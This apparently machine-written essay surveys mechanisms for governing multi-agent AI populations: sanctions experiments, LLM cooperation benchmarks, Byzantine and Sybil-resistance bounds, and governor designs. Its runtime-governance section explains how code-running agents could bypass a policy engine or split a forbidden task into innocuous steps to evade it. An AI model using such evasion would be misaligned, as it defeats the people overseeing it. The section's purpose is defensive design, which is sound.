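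Fehr and Gächter also shuffled the order in which contributions appeared on the screen, so that no one could build a reputation from round to round. Immediate sanctions therefore work without lasting identities, provided the offender has something to lose when it breaks the rule. This is an advantage over the threat of lost cooperation.

Contributions don't measure the whole effect of sanctions, because sanctions also use up resources. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) ran experiments in which people drew on a shared resource, and some groups could talk, sanction each other, or do both. Groups that could do neither captured about 21% of the gains available. Sanctions without discussion raised this to about 37%, but subtracting the fines and the fees people paid to impose them left about 9%, so these groups ended up worse off than those that could do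 neither.

Groups that talked once and then chose to adopt sanctions did far better, capturing about 93% of the possible gains, or about 90% after costs. Some of that success may be due to the kind of group that chooses sanctions. Even so, the result is strong evidence for self-governance, because no outside authority enforced anything.

People also come to prefer groups that allow punishment. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), participants chose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Most avoided the group with sanctions at first, but 92.9% had joined it by the final rounds.

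Retaliation is a serious weakness of peer sanctions. Nikiforakis repeated Fehr and Gächter's design but let participants retaliate against those who had punished them. Contributions then declined about as fast as they did without punishment, and tended towards complete free-riding, both in groups that stayed together and in groups that changed. An agent that can fine others can usually fine whoever fined it, so a population that relies on peer sanctions needs some way to distinguish punishment from revenge.

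### Paying for enforcement in advance

The members can also fund a body that punishes on their behalf, which is called a *pooled sanction*. Offenders then have no individual punisher to retaliate against. The fee also exposes second-order free-riders. Under peer sanctions, an agent that would never punish looks the same as one that would as long as everyone obeys the rule, but when every member owes a fee each round, a missed payment shows immediately.

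On the shared service, the expected fine has to be at least 1.8, so a 5% chance of detection requires a fine of 36. If each agent pays a fee of 1 per round for better monitoring, the chance of detection rises to 50% and a fine of 3.6 is enough. An agent that skips the fee saves 1, but the others are certain to notice, so any fine above 1 deters it. The arrangement costs 30 per round and protects 120.

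However, members pay the fee even when there is nobody to punish. *Social Learning Promotes Institutions for Governing the Commons* (Sigmund, De Silva et al., 2010) compared the two systems in a mathematical model where people imitate those who do well. Peer punishment did better when second-order free-riders went unpunished, because it was cheaper, but pooled punishment did better when they were punished too. In the model, pooled punishment is more stable but somewhat less efficient, so a small population that rarely has breaches may do better without it.

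Governance is still distributed if the thirty agents take turns running a pooled body. A separate monitor that they hire is a governor, even though they pay for it and could dismiss it.

Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans*, tested a single enforcer with 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives. In each group, one person, chosen by lottery or election, had the sole power to sanction the others. Contributions were higher with an enforcer than without one, and higher still when the enforcer was elected rather than chosen by lot. The experiment had no peer-punishment condition, so it doesn't show that a central enforcer works better than peers. It does suggest that people respond to the source of an enforcer's authority as well as to the size of the penalties. Whether language-model agents would respond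 the same way is an open question.

### Language models prefer to reward

*Corrupted by Reasoning* adapts the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues to groups of seven language-model agents. In each of fifteen rounds, every agent chose to join a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how many of 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's total was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. Members of the sanctioning group could then pay 1 token to give another member 1 token or to take 3 away. The agents could not talk to each other, and their identifiers changed every round.

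| Participants | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share choosing sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

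The best model contributed as much as people did, but humans punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more often than it punished. GPT-4o hardly punished at all. Joining the sanctioning group was also a weaker sign of how much a model would contribute than the human results would suggest. The o3-mini agents always joined it but gave only about half of their tokens, while GPT-4o mini gave more although it joined much less often.

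The preference for rewards matters because rewards are a weak way to deter cheating in this game. If all seven agents are in the sanctioning group, one that contributes nothing keeps 20 tokens and loses about 4.6 from its share of the common pot, so it gains about 15.4. The other six can cancel that gain by spending one token each on punishment, which takes 18 tokens from the cheater. To do the same with rewards, they would have to give every contributor at least 16 tokens in every round. If the threat of punishment works, the agents spend nothing on it because there is nobody to punish, but they have to keep giving rewards for as long as the agents comply. A selfish agent could also collect rewards without giving any.

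*Corrupted by Reasoning* points out that it is unclear whether these models understand deterrence. A group that cooperates because its members happen to be generous could be vulnerable to a newcomer that is not. The experiment didn't test this, because all seven agents in a group used the same model. It also dates from early 2025, and each model had at most five runs, so the ranking is weak evidence about current systems. The difference in method is more interesting, because it appeared in all nine configurations tested.

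### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models and compared four mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. It used four social dilemmas, including a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

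Under *repetition*, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round. The gain from defecting is 1 and the later loss is 1 per round, so by the earlier formula cooperation requires a $D$ of only 0.5. Under *reputation*, players change partners every round and see the new partner's recent history. In one version, they also see the history of the partner's previous partners.

*Mediation* lets players delegate their moves to a third party with a published plan. For example, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and not delegating earns at most 1. Under a *contract*, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. If a defector must pay the other player 2, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does.

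Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation among rational players, although universal defection usually remains possible. They then had six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two configurations of Gemini 3 Flash, play each other in every combination, and told each one to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which more successful models gradually replaced less successful ones.

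| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time, whether or not they used reasoning. People, by contrast, began by contributing 40% to 60% of their tokens in a survey of twelve experiments cited by Fehr and Gächter, even though giving nothing would have earned them more. Cooperation in human groups usually starts at some moderate level and then declines, so punishment can help preserve it. These models showed very little cooperation to begin with. Being told to maximise their own points may partly explain this, since the prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* set no such goal.

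The last column is encouraging for distributed governance. In Willis and colleagues' simulations, copying successful users made large groups more selfish. Here, the same kind of pressure produced almost full cooperation once a mechanism made cooperation profitable. Repetition reached 0.99 without a third party. But these games had only two or three players, who could see exactly what the others had done, so it would be risky to expect the same from hundreds of anonymous agents.

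Reputation was the real disappointment, and it is also the mechanism that a large population with changing partners would most need. The models did not reward good behaviour. They cooperated *less* with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. More information about past partners lowered cooperation, and so did a higher chance of future rounds, which should have raised it. Tewolde and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001), in which people tended to give more under indirect reciprocity than under direct reciprocity. (That experiment used a different form of indirect reciprocity, where receiving help leads people to help someone else.)

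One explanation is that a raw history is hard to judge. An agent that defected last round may have been cheating or punishing a cheat, and every new partner has to work out which. The law merchant spared traders this task by reporting only whether someone had an unpaid judgment. *CoopEval* did not test such a judge, but models did better with shorter histories, which makes the idea worth trying.

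Mediation and contracts worked best in the mixed population. Each agent wrote a proposal for a mediator or contract, and the group chose one by a vote in which agents could approve as many proposals as they liked. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection for each player, whatever the others did. The less capable models often failed to delegate to a mediator even when it was in their interest, which helps explain why contracts scored higher than mediation.

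However, the experiment's software enforced these terms for the agents by carrying out the mediator's published plan and transferring every payment that a contract required. In a real deployment, the agents would need a third party they could trust to do this, or a way to get the same result through their own messages.

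## Checking whether the agents' own messages can replace a trusted third party

A *mediator* is a trusted third party that takes private reports from agents and advises each one what to do. In its basic form, the agents still choose their own actions, but the mediators in *CoopEval* could also act for any agent that delegated to them. Game theorists and computer scientists have worked out when agents can get the same results by exchanging messages with each other instead.

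### What private advice adds

Suppose two flats share a small boiler, and each flat's agent can draw heat lightly or heavily. If both draw heavily, the boiler trips and neither flat gets any heat. Each cell gives agent A's payoff first and agent B's second.

| | B draws lightly | B draws heavily |
|---|---|---|
| **A draws lightly** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **A draws heavily** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two equilibria, one agent draws heavily and the other lightly, but both agents want to be the heavy one. If they toss a coin to decide who that is, each earns 4.5 on average. In a third equilibrium, each agent independently draws lightly two thirds of the time. Each then earns about 4.67 on average, and the boiler trips in one round out of nine.

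A mediator can improve on this. It picks one of three plans with equal probability: both light, only A heavy, or only B heavy. It then tells each agent only its own part. An agent that hears "heavy" knows the other heard "light", so obeying earns 7 and disobeying earns 6. An agent that hears "light" knows only that the other is equally likely to have heard either word. Obeying earns it 4 on average, while drawing heavily would earn 3.5. Both agents therefore follow the advice, and each earns 5 on average.

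The game theorist Robert Aumann introduced this idea in 1974. A *correlated equilibrium* is a lottery over joint plans in which no agent gains by ignoring its own recommendation, as long as the others follow theirs. In the boiler game, the recommendations have to be private. If both agents could see the whole plan, each would draw heavily whenever the other was due to draw lightly, so they wouldn't follow the plan that earns 6 each.

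A mediator can also combine facts that the agents want to keep secret. Messages can sometimes do the same job. Suppose three agents need 3, 5 and 4 units of heat and want to know the total without revealing their individual figures. They can calculate it as follows, keeping only the last two digits of every sum:

1. Each agent splits its figure into three random numbers that add up to it. The first agent might split 3 into 40, 91 and 72, which make 203, or 3 without the hundreds. The others might split 5 into 17, 60 and 28, and 4 into 88, 9 and 7.
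2. Each agent keeps one of its numbers and sends one to each of the others.
3. Each agent adds up the three numbers it now holds and announces the result. The announcements here are 45, 60 and 7.
4. The announcements add up to 112, so the total demand is 12.

Each agent sees only one of the three numbers from each neighbour, and that number is random on its own. The method works as long as everyone follows it. But the last agent to announce its result has already heard the other two, so it can work out the true total, announce a false number, and be the only one to know how much heat the flats need.

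### Why three cannot tolerate one liar

Lying is harder to deal with when an agent can tell different lies to different listeners. Computer scientists call this a *Byzantine fault*, meaning a failure in which a participant may behave arbitrarily. The name comes from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, who imagined generals besieging a city and communicating by messenger. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. A solution must meet two conditions:

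- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant claims to have heard "retreat". The second lieutenant may be lying, in which case the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must obey the order to attack. Or the commander may be the traitor and have sent two different orders. The first lieutenant can't tell these cases apart, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, a lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander must always retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack while the other retreats.

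The argument extends to larger groups. If some method let $3t$ generals cope with $t$ traitors, three generals could each simulate a third of that group and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible. The number of participants $n$ must therefore exceed $3t$. Engineers had generally assumed that three processors could tolerate a fault in one of them, until Pease, Shostak and Lamport showed otherwise in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*. Lamport and colleagues proved that the same limit applies to approximate agreement, where the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other.

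Four generals can still coordinate if one of them is a traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant tells the other two what he heard, and each follows the majority of the three reports he now has. If one lieutenant is the traitor, each loyal lieutenant has at least two true reports, so he follows the commander's order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on what they heard, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision. More traitors require more rounds of relaying, and the number of messages grows quickly.

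Signatures remove the limit. If nobody can forge or alter a loyal general's signed order, loyal lieutenants can agree on a commander's order however many traitors there are. Two lieutenants who compare orders can see if the commander signed both "attack" and "retreat", and then follow a rule agreed in advance, such as retreating when in doubt. But if the group then settles a question by majority vote, the loyal members still have to outnumber the traitors.

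### How many agents it takes to replace a mediator

Agents with different owners may be selfish as well as faulty. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern (2006) combined the two problems, and Abraham, Dolev and Halpern worked out how large a group has to be to replace a trusted third party in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (2007). They allow for up to $k$ agents that collude to raise their own payoffs, and up to $t$ agents that may do anything, perhaps because they are malicious, broken or pursuing a goal the others don't know about.

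Let $\sigma$ be the behaviour that the mediator's plan calls for and $u_i$ the payoff of agent $i$. The notation $(\sigma_{-T}, \tau_T)$ means that the agents in a group $T$ switch to some other behaviour $\tau$ while everyone else keeps to $\sigma$. A plan is *$(k,t)$-robust* if it meets two conditions. The first is that no group $T$ of up to $t$ agents can harm an agent outside it:

$$u_i(\sigma_{-T}, \tau_T) \ge u_i(\sigma) \quad \text{for every } i \notin T$$

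The second is that no separate group $K$ of up to $k$ agents can find a deviation that makes all its members better off, even with help from $T$. In other words, it must be impossible that

$$u_i(\sigma_{-(K \cup T)}, \tau_{K \cup T}) > u_i(\sigma_{-T}, \tau_T) \quad \text{for every } i \in K$$

Abraham, Dolev and Halpern show that agents with private channels to one another can replace any mediator whose plan is $(k,t)$-robust if

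$$n > 3k + 3t$$

Four agents are therefore enough if each is selfish but none collude or malfunction, since $k$ is 1 and $t$ is 0. Ten agents can tolerate two colluders and one unpredictable agent, because 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 is 9, which is less than 10. Tolerating two of each would in general take at least thirteen agents.

Smaller groups can do without a trusted third party if they have something more than private channels. In the table, "approximate" means an agent might still gain by deviating, but only by an amount the designers can make as small as they like.

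| What the agents have | $n$ must exceed | Smallest group for $k=2$, $t=1$ | Smallest group for $k=2$, $t=2$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private channels only | $3k+3t$ | 10 | 13 | Exact |
| Known payoffs and a punishment strategy | $2k+3t$ | 8 | 11 | Exact |
| A broadcast channel | $2k+2t$ | 7 | 9 | Approximate |
| Cryptography | $k+3t$ | 6 | 9 | Approximate |
| Cryptography and a public-key infrastructure | $k+t$ | 4 | 5 | Approximate |

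A *punishment strategy* is a fallback that leaves everyone worse off than the original plan if all but $k+t$ agents adopt it. On the shared service with thirty agents, overdrawing is a punishment strategy against a few deviators, since it cuts earnings from 10 to about 6. The threat to overdraw is credible, but some punishment strategies are not, because carrying one out may badly hurt the agents that punish, as Abraham, Dolev and Halpern acknowledge.

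A *broadcast channel* guarantees that every agent receives the same message, so a liar can't tell different agents different things. A *public-key infrastructure* certifies which cryptographic key belongs to which participant, so that others can check that participant's signatures.

These are worst-case limits. Below each threshold, at least one game has a mediator that the agents cannot replace, but other mediators may still be replaceable. A designer with a simple problem, such as adding up demand for heat, might need fewer agents than the table requires.

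Groups too small for the first threshold also can't set a fixed limit on the length of their conversation. In one game that Abraham, Dolev and Halpern use to prove this, three players hold parts of a secret. A player loses 3 if it fails to work out the secret. If it succeeds, it earns 1 when everyone else succeeds too and 2 when somebody else fails. With a fixed limit, there must be a round in which a player receives the last information it needs. Another player can send it a false message in that round, when it is too late for the others to punish the cheating. The length of the conversation must therefore be random, so that a player who plans to cheat cannot be sure which round is decisive.

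The table assumes that agents exchange messages in synchronised rounds, so an agent's silence is evidence of a fault. On the internet, a message may simply be late. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) shows that without synchronised rounds, agents with private channels can replace a mediator with no chance of error if $n$ exceeds $4k+4t$. *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems* (Geffner and Halpern, 2021) proves that no smaller threshold works in general. The group of ten with two colluders and one unpredictable agent is therefore too small, since it would need thirteen members. Ten is enough if the agents' owners accept a small probability of error, because the threshold then falls back to $3k+3t$.

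Uncertainty about the agents' goals can matter as much as the number of agents. With cryptography but no public-key infrastructure, ten agents can tolerate three colluders and two unpredictable agents ($3 + 3 \times 2 = 9$), but not two colluders and three unpredictable ones ($2 + 3 \times 3 = 11$). An agent counts towards $k$, the number of colluders, only if the others know its payoffs. Companies rarely know the exact goals of each other's agents, and language-model agents don't always pursue the goals in their instructions. A cautious designer of a mixed population should therefore count most agents whose goals are in doubt towards $t$, the number of unpredictable agents, which makes it harder for the group to replace a trusted third party.

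Replacing the mediator does not remove the need for trust. The last row of the table has by far the lowest threshold, but it relies on whoever runs the public-key infrastructure. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern accept that this partly shifts trust elsewhere, and that three companies negotiating a deal could hire an auditing firm as their mediator. They argue for messages because alliances on the internet shift constantly, so a group may not have time to hire a mediator even if it can find one it trusts. They add that people may find private channels and a key infrastructure more trustworthy than an intermediary, and easier to work with. Lack of time is a fair reason for short-lived groups of agents to use messages, but a weaker one for a building whose tenants stay for years.

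### One agent under many names

All of these thresholds count participants, so they guarantee nothing if one participant can pose as several. Suppose the unpredictable agent in the group of ten with two colluders registers one extra name. The group now appears to have eleven members, two of them unpredictable, and would need at least thirteen for the guarantee to hold.

Using many names in this way is called a *Sybil attack*. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, argued that a large system can't prevent it without a central authority that vouches for identities, except under unrealistic conditions. A newcomer without such an authority can show that two names belong to two separate participants only by doing something that one participant couldn't do alone. For example, an agent could send each name a random number $y$ and demand a quick solution to this puzzle:

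$$\text{find } x \text{ and } z \text{ such that } \text{hash}(x\,|\,y\,|\,z) \text{ ends in } m \text{ zeros}$$

The bars mean the values are joined end to end. A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that nobody can predict without computing it, so the only way to solve the puzzle is to keep trying values. Each extra zero doubles the expected work, but checking a solution takes only one calculation.

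Douceur shows four ways to get around such tests:

- **Better hardware.** The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant. An attacker with 1,000 times as much computing power can solve 1,000 puzzles in the same time and register 1,000 names.
- **Reusing the hardware.** If the names don't all take the test at the same moment, an attacker can pass it under one name, then another, without limit.
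- **False references.** Suppose an agent accepts any newcomer that five accepted names vouch for. An attacker that controls five names can then vouch for as many more as it likes.
- **Testing at different times.** Suppose thirty honest agents test newcomers on their own schedules, and five references are enough. An attacker with no more power than anyone else can present a different name to each group of five, and end up with six.

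To rule out all four, participants would need nearly identical resources, everyone would have to test everyone else at the same time, and the number of references required would have to exceed the number of faulty participants. These conditions look even less realistic for AI agents than they did for the file-sharing networks of 2002, because one owner may run an agent on a laptop while another rents a data centre, and copying a software agent takes almost no effort.

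Some systems that seem to work without an authority depend on one their designers have overlooked. Douceur points to a storage network that identified each computer partly by its internet address. The network's protection came from the organisations that allocate those addresses, so a proposed privacy feature that let computers change addresses would have undermined it.

### Counting money or computing power instead of names

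Blockchains, which are shared records maintained by many computers, address the problem Douceur raised by basing influence on resources instead of the number of participants. A participant's influence depends on how much computing power it uses to solve puzzles under *proof of work*, or how much money it locks up under *proof of stake*. Someone with 5% of the locked-up money has 5% of the influence, whether it is under one name or a thousand, so false names bring no advantage. The thresholds then apply to the share of computing power or money that faulty and colluding participants control.

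Proof of work is wasteful by design. Suppose each of the thirty agents on the shared service spends 1 per round on puzzles, or 30 in total. An attacker with equally efficient hardware can get a third of all the computing power by spending 15 per round, since 15 is a third of 45. If a third is enough to disrupt the group's decisions, an attack is profitable whenever it brings in more than 15 per round. To deter attacks, the honest agents therefore have to spend at least twice as much as an attacker could gain. Good governance of the service is worth at most 120 per round, so if a successful attack would bring in more than 60 per round, the puzzles cost more than the governance is worth.

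Proof of stake is cheaper because agents lock up money instead of spending it. Honest agents lose only what that money could have earned elsewhere, and the group can confiscate the stake of a participant that it catches cheating. But a rich owner can buy control. In a building, the tenant with the most money would have the most say over the heating. Both methods give up the principle of one agent, one vote, which may be acceptable in a financial market but less so where agents represent people with equal rights.

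*Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tests another approach with simulated and real robots. The robots jointly estimate how much of a floor is white and expel any member that appears on at least half of the submitted lists of suspects. A new robot can join only when an old one leaves, which limits how fast an attacker can add members. A newcomer must also submit a number of valid estimates before it can vote. Raising that number from one to ten reduced wrongful expulsions and made the swarm's estimates more accurate.

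This probation slows a Sybil attack, but it can't reveal whether two newcomers have the same controller. When faulty robots kept their lies small enough to avoid an older detection method, about a third of the swarm remained faulty. The shared record also uses *proof of authority*, in which only approved identities can add entries, so the system still relies on a list of recognised members. Sybil attacks are also easier with software agents, because an attacker can copy them instead of having to build or buy more robots.

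### What an identity registry would have to do

The remaining option is a trusted authority, which Douceur thought necessary. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls trusted certification the most commonly cited solution and the only one that could eliminate the attack completely. The certifier must ensure that each participant gets exactly one identity, which in practice means a manual or in-person check. This can be expensive and slow in a large system. The certifier must also detect and revoke lost or stolen identities.

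An in-person check can be applied to an agent's owner, though not to the agent itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposed identifiers for individual agents and ways to bind each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. An identifier alone shows that two messages came from the same agent. Protecting a vote requires the link to an owner, because one company can run a thousand genuine agents. If a company controls four agents in a group of ten, all four count towards $k$, and a group with only private channels would need at least thirteen members.

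A registry that recorded owners could limit each owner to one vote. It would also help identify a banned agent that returns under a new name, since the new agent would have the same owner on record. An owner could still register agents through friends or shell companies, so the registry would make a Sybil attack harder but not impossible.

Like any governor, a registrar is hardest to appoint in open environments, where nobody has the authority to require registration. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the infrastructure gaps that still limit the available controls. One possible solution is to have several registrars that recognise one another, but an attacker could then look for the least careful one.

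A registrar is a governor that enforces a single rule about names and leaves the agents to make and enforce the rest. However, refusing or revoking a name can shut an agent out of the whole population, so even this small role gives the registrar considerable power.

### Shared errors and physical force

The theorems limit how many agents can be faulty but don't cover what causes the faults. Ten agents that run on the same language model may have separate owners and valid identities, yet one misleading document could fool all ten. If it fools five of them, $t$ is 5, and a group with only private channels would need at least sixteen members. Designers should estimate how many agents could fail from the same cause rather than assume that they fail independently.

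Agreement also doesn't make the agents' information correct. Lamport and colleagues note that their method guarantees only that all the working processors use the same input. If a broken meter reports that a flat has used no heat, the agents can all agree on the false reading. They need several independent meters, as well as a way to agree on what those meters show.

Finally, these results cover only the weakest kind of third party, a mediator that just gives advice. Agents can settle how much one of them owes under a contract by exchanging messages, but messages cannot take money from an agent that refuses to pay. A program on a blockchain can take the money if the agent has deposited it there in advance, but it cannot withhold heat in the same way. If a flat keeps drawing more heat than its share, the other agents can agree unanimously that it has broken the rule, but the boiler will keep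 supplying it until someone who controls the valve turns it down.

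## Designing a separate governing entity

The designer of a separate governor for the boiler's valve has to decide what information the governor gets and when it can intervene. The table lists four designs, which a real system can combine.

| Design | What the governor sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Each proposed action and the steps that led to it | Approves, pauses or blocks the action |
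| Incentive-setter | The state of the system and the agents' choices | Changes the payoffs or the permitted actions, then adjusts to the response |
| Judge | Evidence of past conduct | Applies published rules and penalties |
| Local controllers | One agent's messages and record each | Apply a law that a single authority wrote |

### A gatekeeper that checks every action

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a *policy engine*, a program that checks each action before an agent carries it out. The engine holds a set of policies. Each policy $j$ takes four inputs and returns a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the action would violate it:

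$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's identity, $P_i$ is the path of steps it has completed, and $s^*$ is the action it proposes. The last input, $\Sigma$, is a shared record of facts that a single agent's path does not contain, such as what data other agents have read.

The path of earlier actions matters because the same action can be harmless in one task and a breach in another. An agent can safely email a report to an outside company after reading public prices, but not after reading customers' accounts. Ordinary access control depends only on the agent's identity and the type of action, so it has to permit both emails or neither.

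The engine combines the policies into one score, the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

Suppose a high-risk agent is about to email a report to a customer. It has read data with a sensitivity of 2 out of 5 and has used about 30 of its 100 allowed steps. Three policies apply.

| Policy | Score before approval | Score after approval |
|---|---|---|
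| A person must approve external messages | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitive data should stay inside the company | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tasks should not run too long | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Combined score | 1 | 0.58 |

The company sets thresholds on the combined score that determine whether the engine lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or *steers*. Steering means pausing the task to give the agent a hint, alert someone or ask for approval. Approval adds a step to the path, so the same email can get a lower score when the engine scores it again.

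To choose the thresholds, the company needs a risk budget $B$, the expected number of rule-breaking tasks it will tolerate. It then tries to get the most useful work from its agents within that budget. The budget alone is not enough, since an engine that blocked every task would always meet it.

The engine can check some policies just once, when a task starts, by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's prompt and tools with that of the version the company approved. For the other policies, it can keep a short summary of the path, such as the highest sensitivity so far, instead of rereading every step.

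The scores are much less exact than the formula makes them look. Multiplying the terms gives the right probability only if violations of different policies are independent. If two policies each return 0.5 because of the same confidential file, they combine to 0.75, even though the real chance of a violation may still be 0.5. Ten policies that each return 0.1 combine to 0.65, which could block an action that none of them would block alone. The step limit in the example also raises the score, even though an agent at step 30 hasn't broken any rule.

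*Runtime Governance* calls calibration the central open problem and recommends that companies log the scores from new policies for a while before enforcing them. This conceptual paper reports no experiments. Its reference implementation currently treats the scores as measures of seriousness. The implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company where two of the authors work.

The budget is also flawed because it counts only the score at the last step of each task. Suppose the engine lets an agent email confidential data at a score of 0.4, and the agent then finishes by saving a note on its own disk. The policy on sensitive data returns 0 for that last step, so the email adds nothing to the total. Counting each task's highest score instead would fix this.

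Agents that can run code may also bypass the engine. If an agent writes a script that calls the email service directly, the email never passes through the engine. If the agent submits the script for approval as a single step, the engine may not detect the separate actions inside it. A company therefore has to confine such code to an environment that reports every call.

*Runtime Governance* also assumes that agents don't plan ways to evade the engine. It calls this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026 but fragile, since an agent with a long memory and access to its own scores could learn to divide a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. The engine could simulate the next few steps before approving the current one, but the simulation might be unreliable too.

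### An incentive-setter that learns from the response

Someone has to write good policies for a gatekeeper. If nobody knows which rules will work, the designer can instead give the governor a goal and let it learn what to restrict.

Pernpeintner, Bartelt and Stuckenschmidt (2021), in *Governing Black-Box Agents in Competitive Multi-Agent Systems*, use simple counting to do this:

1. For each agent, the governor counts how often it has chosen each action in each state of the system.
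2. The governor turns these counts into probabilities for the agents' next actions and calculates the expected cost to the system.
3. If the cost is above a set limit, the governor removes an action that is both costly and likely.
4. It recalculates the cost and keeps removing actions until the cost is below the limit.
5. The agents choose from the remaining actions, and the governor updates its counts.

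Suppose that at the morning peak, a tenant's agent has drawn heat heavily 12 times, moderately 6 times and lightly twice. These actions cost the building 10, 3 and 0 respectively, so the expected cost is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 3, or 6.9. This exceeds the building's limit of 2.5, so the governor bans heavy use. If the agent keeps the same balance between its other two actions, it will now draw moderately three quarters of the time. The expected cost is then 2.25, so the governor bans nothing else.

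Pernpeintner and colleagues prove that this method always brings the expected cost below the limit without restricting the agents more than necessary. But the expected cost depends on past behaviour. If the tenant's agent responds to the ban by drawing moderately every time, the real cost is 3, and the governor can correct this only after seeing the new behaviour.

Pernpeintner avoids having the governor work out what each agent wants and predict its response, because an agent's actions can be misleading. The agent may be anticipating a competitor's move, giving way to a stronger competitor, or bluffing.

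In simulations, the counting method substantially reduced the governor's costs, and the governor needed fewer restrictions as it learned. The effect weakened as the number of agents grew. The method also treats each agent separately, so it cannot apply what it has learned to a new agent.

Oesterle and colleagues replaced the counts with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. After every round, the governor becomes more likely to choose sets of permitted actions that led to good results. Training never ends because the agents can change their strategies while the governor learns.

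They tested this governor on a coordination game with agents seated in a circle. Each agent plays a card and can see only its neighbours' cards. An agent earns a reward for matching both neighbours, while the governor earns one only when the whole circle plays the same card. The comparison included agents with no governor and a "full control" system in which the governor learned to dictate every card.

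| Agents and cards | No governor | Full control | Governor that restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 3 cards | Good | Almost perfect | Almost perfect |
| 10 agents, 5 cards | Some success | Good | Good |
| 15 agents, 7 cards | No success | About half as good as restricting | Best |
| 20 agents, 10 cards | No success | No success | Some success in 4 of 10 runs |

The restricting governor could have allowed only one card at a time, but in the largest game it left the agents about half of the cards. Oesterle and colleagues attribute its success to combining the governor's view of the whole circle with the agents' knowledge of when they matched their neighbours.

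The result is weaker evidence about planning than it seems. A person could win every round by telling all the agents to play the first card. The fully controlling governor failed because it had to discover such a rule by chance. With twenty agents and ten cards, random play produces a match about once in $10^{19}$ rounds, so the governor had almost no rewards to learn from. The agents under full control also didn't get the separate reward for matching neighbours.

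The experiment therefore suggests that a governor should leave agents some freedom when it doesn't know a good rule and they have useful local knowledge. It doesn't show that a governor can use restrictions to manage agents whose goals differ from its own. Oesterle and colleagues note that the agents' and governor's goals were strongly correlated, and leave conflicts between them to later research, although such conflicts are the main reason to govern a stock market or a shared heating plant.

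Keeping the restrictions light was also difficult. When Oesterle and colleagues penalised the governor for each restriction, it dropped nearly all of them early in training. In many runs it then never earned a reward, even in small games.

A governor can also change agents' payoffs without forbidding any action. In the AI Economist (Zheng et al., 2020), simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses while a planner learned to set income tax rates. The planner's rates balanced equality and productivity better than the standard tax formulas tested. Some workers learned to alternate between high and low incomes to reduce their tax.

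The thirty agents on the shared service show why learning the right charge can be hard. Each gains 1.8 by overdrawing, so any charge below 1.8 has no effect and any charge above it stops them all. A governor that starts at zero and raises the charge in small steps will see no improvement until the charge exceeds 1.8, and may conclude before then that charging doesn't work. Learning is easier if the agents gain different amounts, because some will stop at lower charges than others.

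### A judge with published penalties

*Institutional AI*, the study of simulated Cournot markets discussed earlier, uses a governor that acts mainly as a judge. Its rules are set out in a *governance graph*, a public document that stays fixed while the agents operate. The graph lists the states an agent can be in, what moves it from one state to another, the penalties that follow, and how an offender can return to good standing. One component looks for evidence of collusion, and another applies the consequences listed in the graph. The system records its decisions in a log that allows additions but no deletions.

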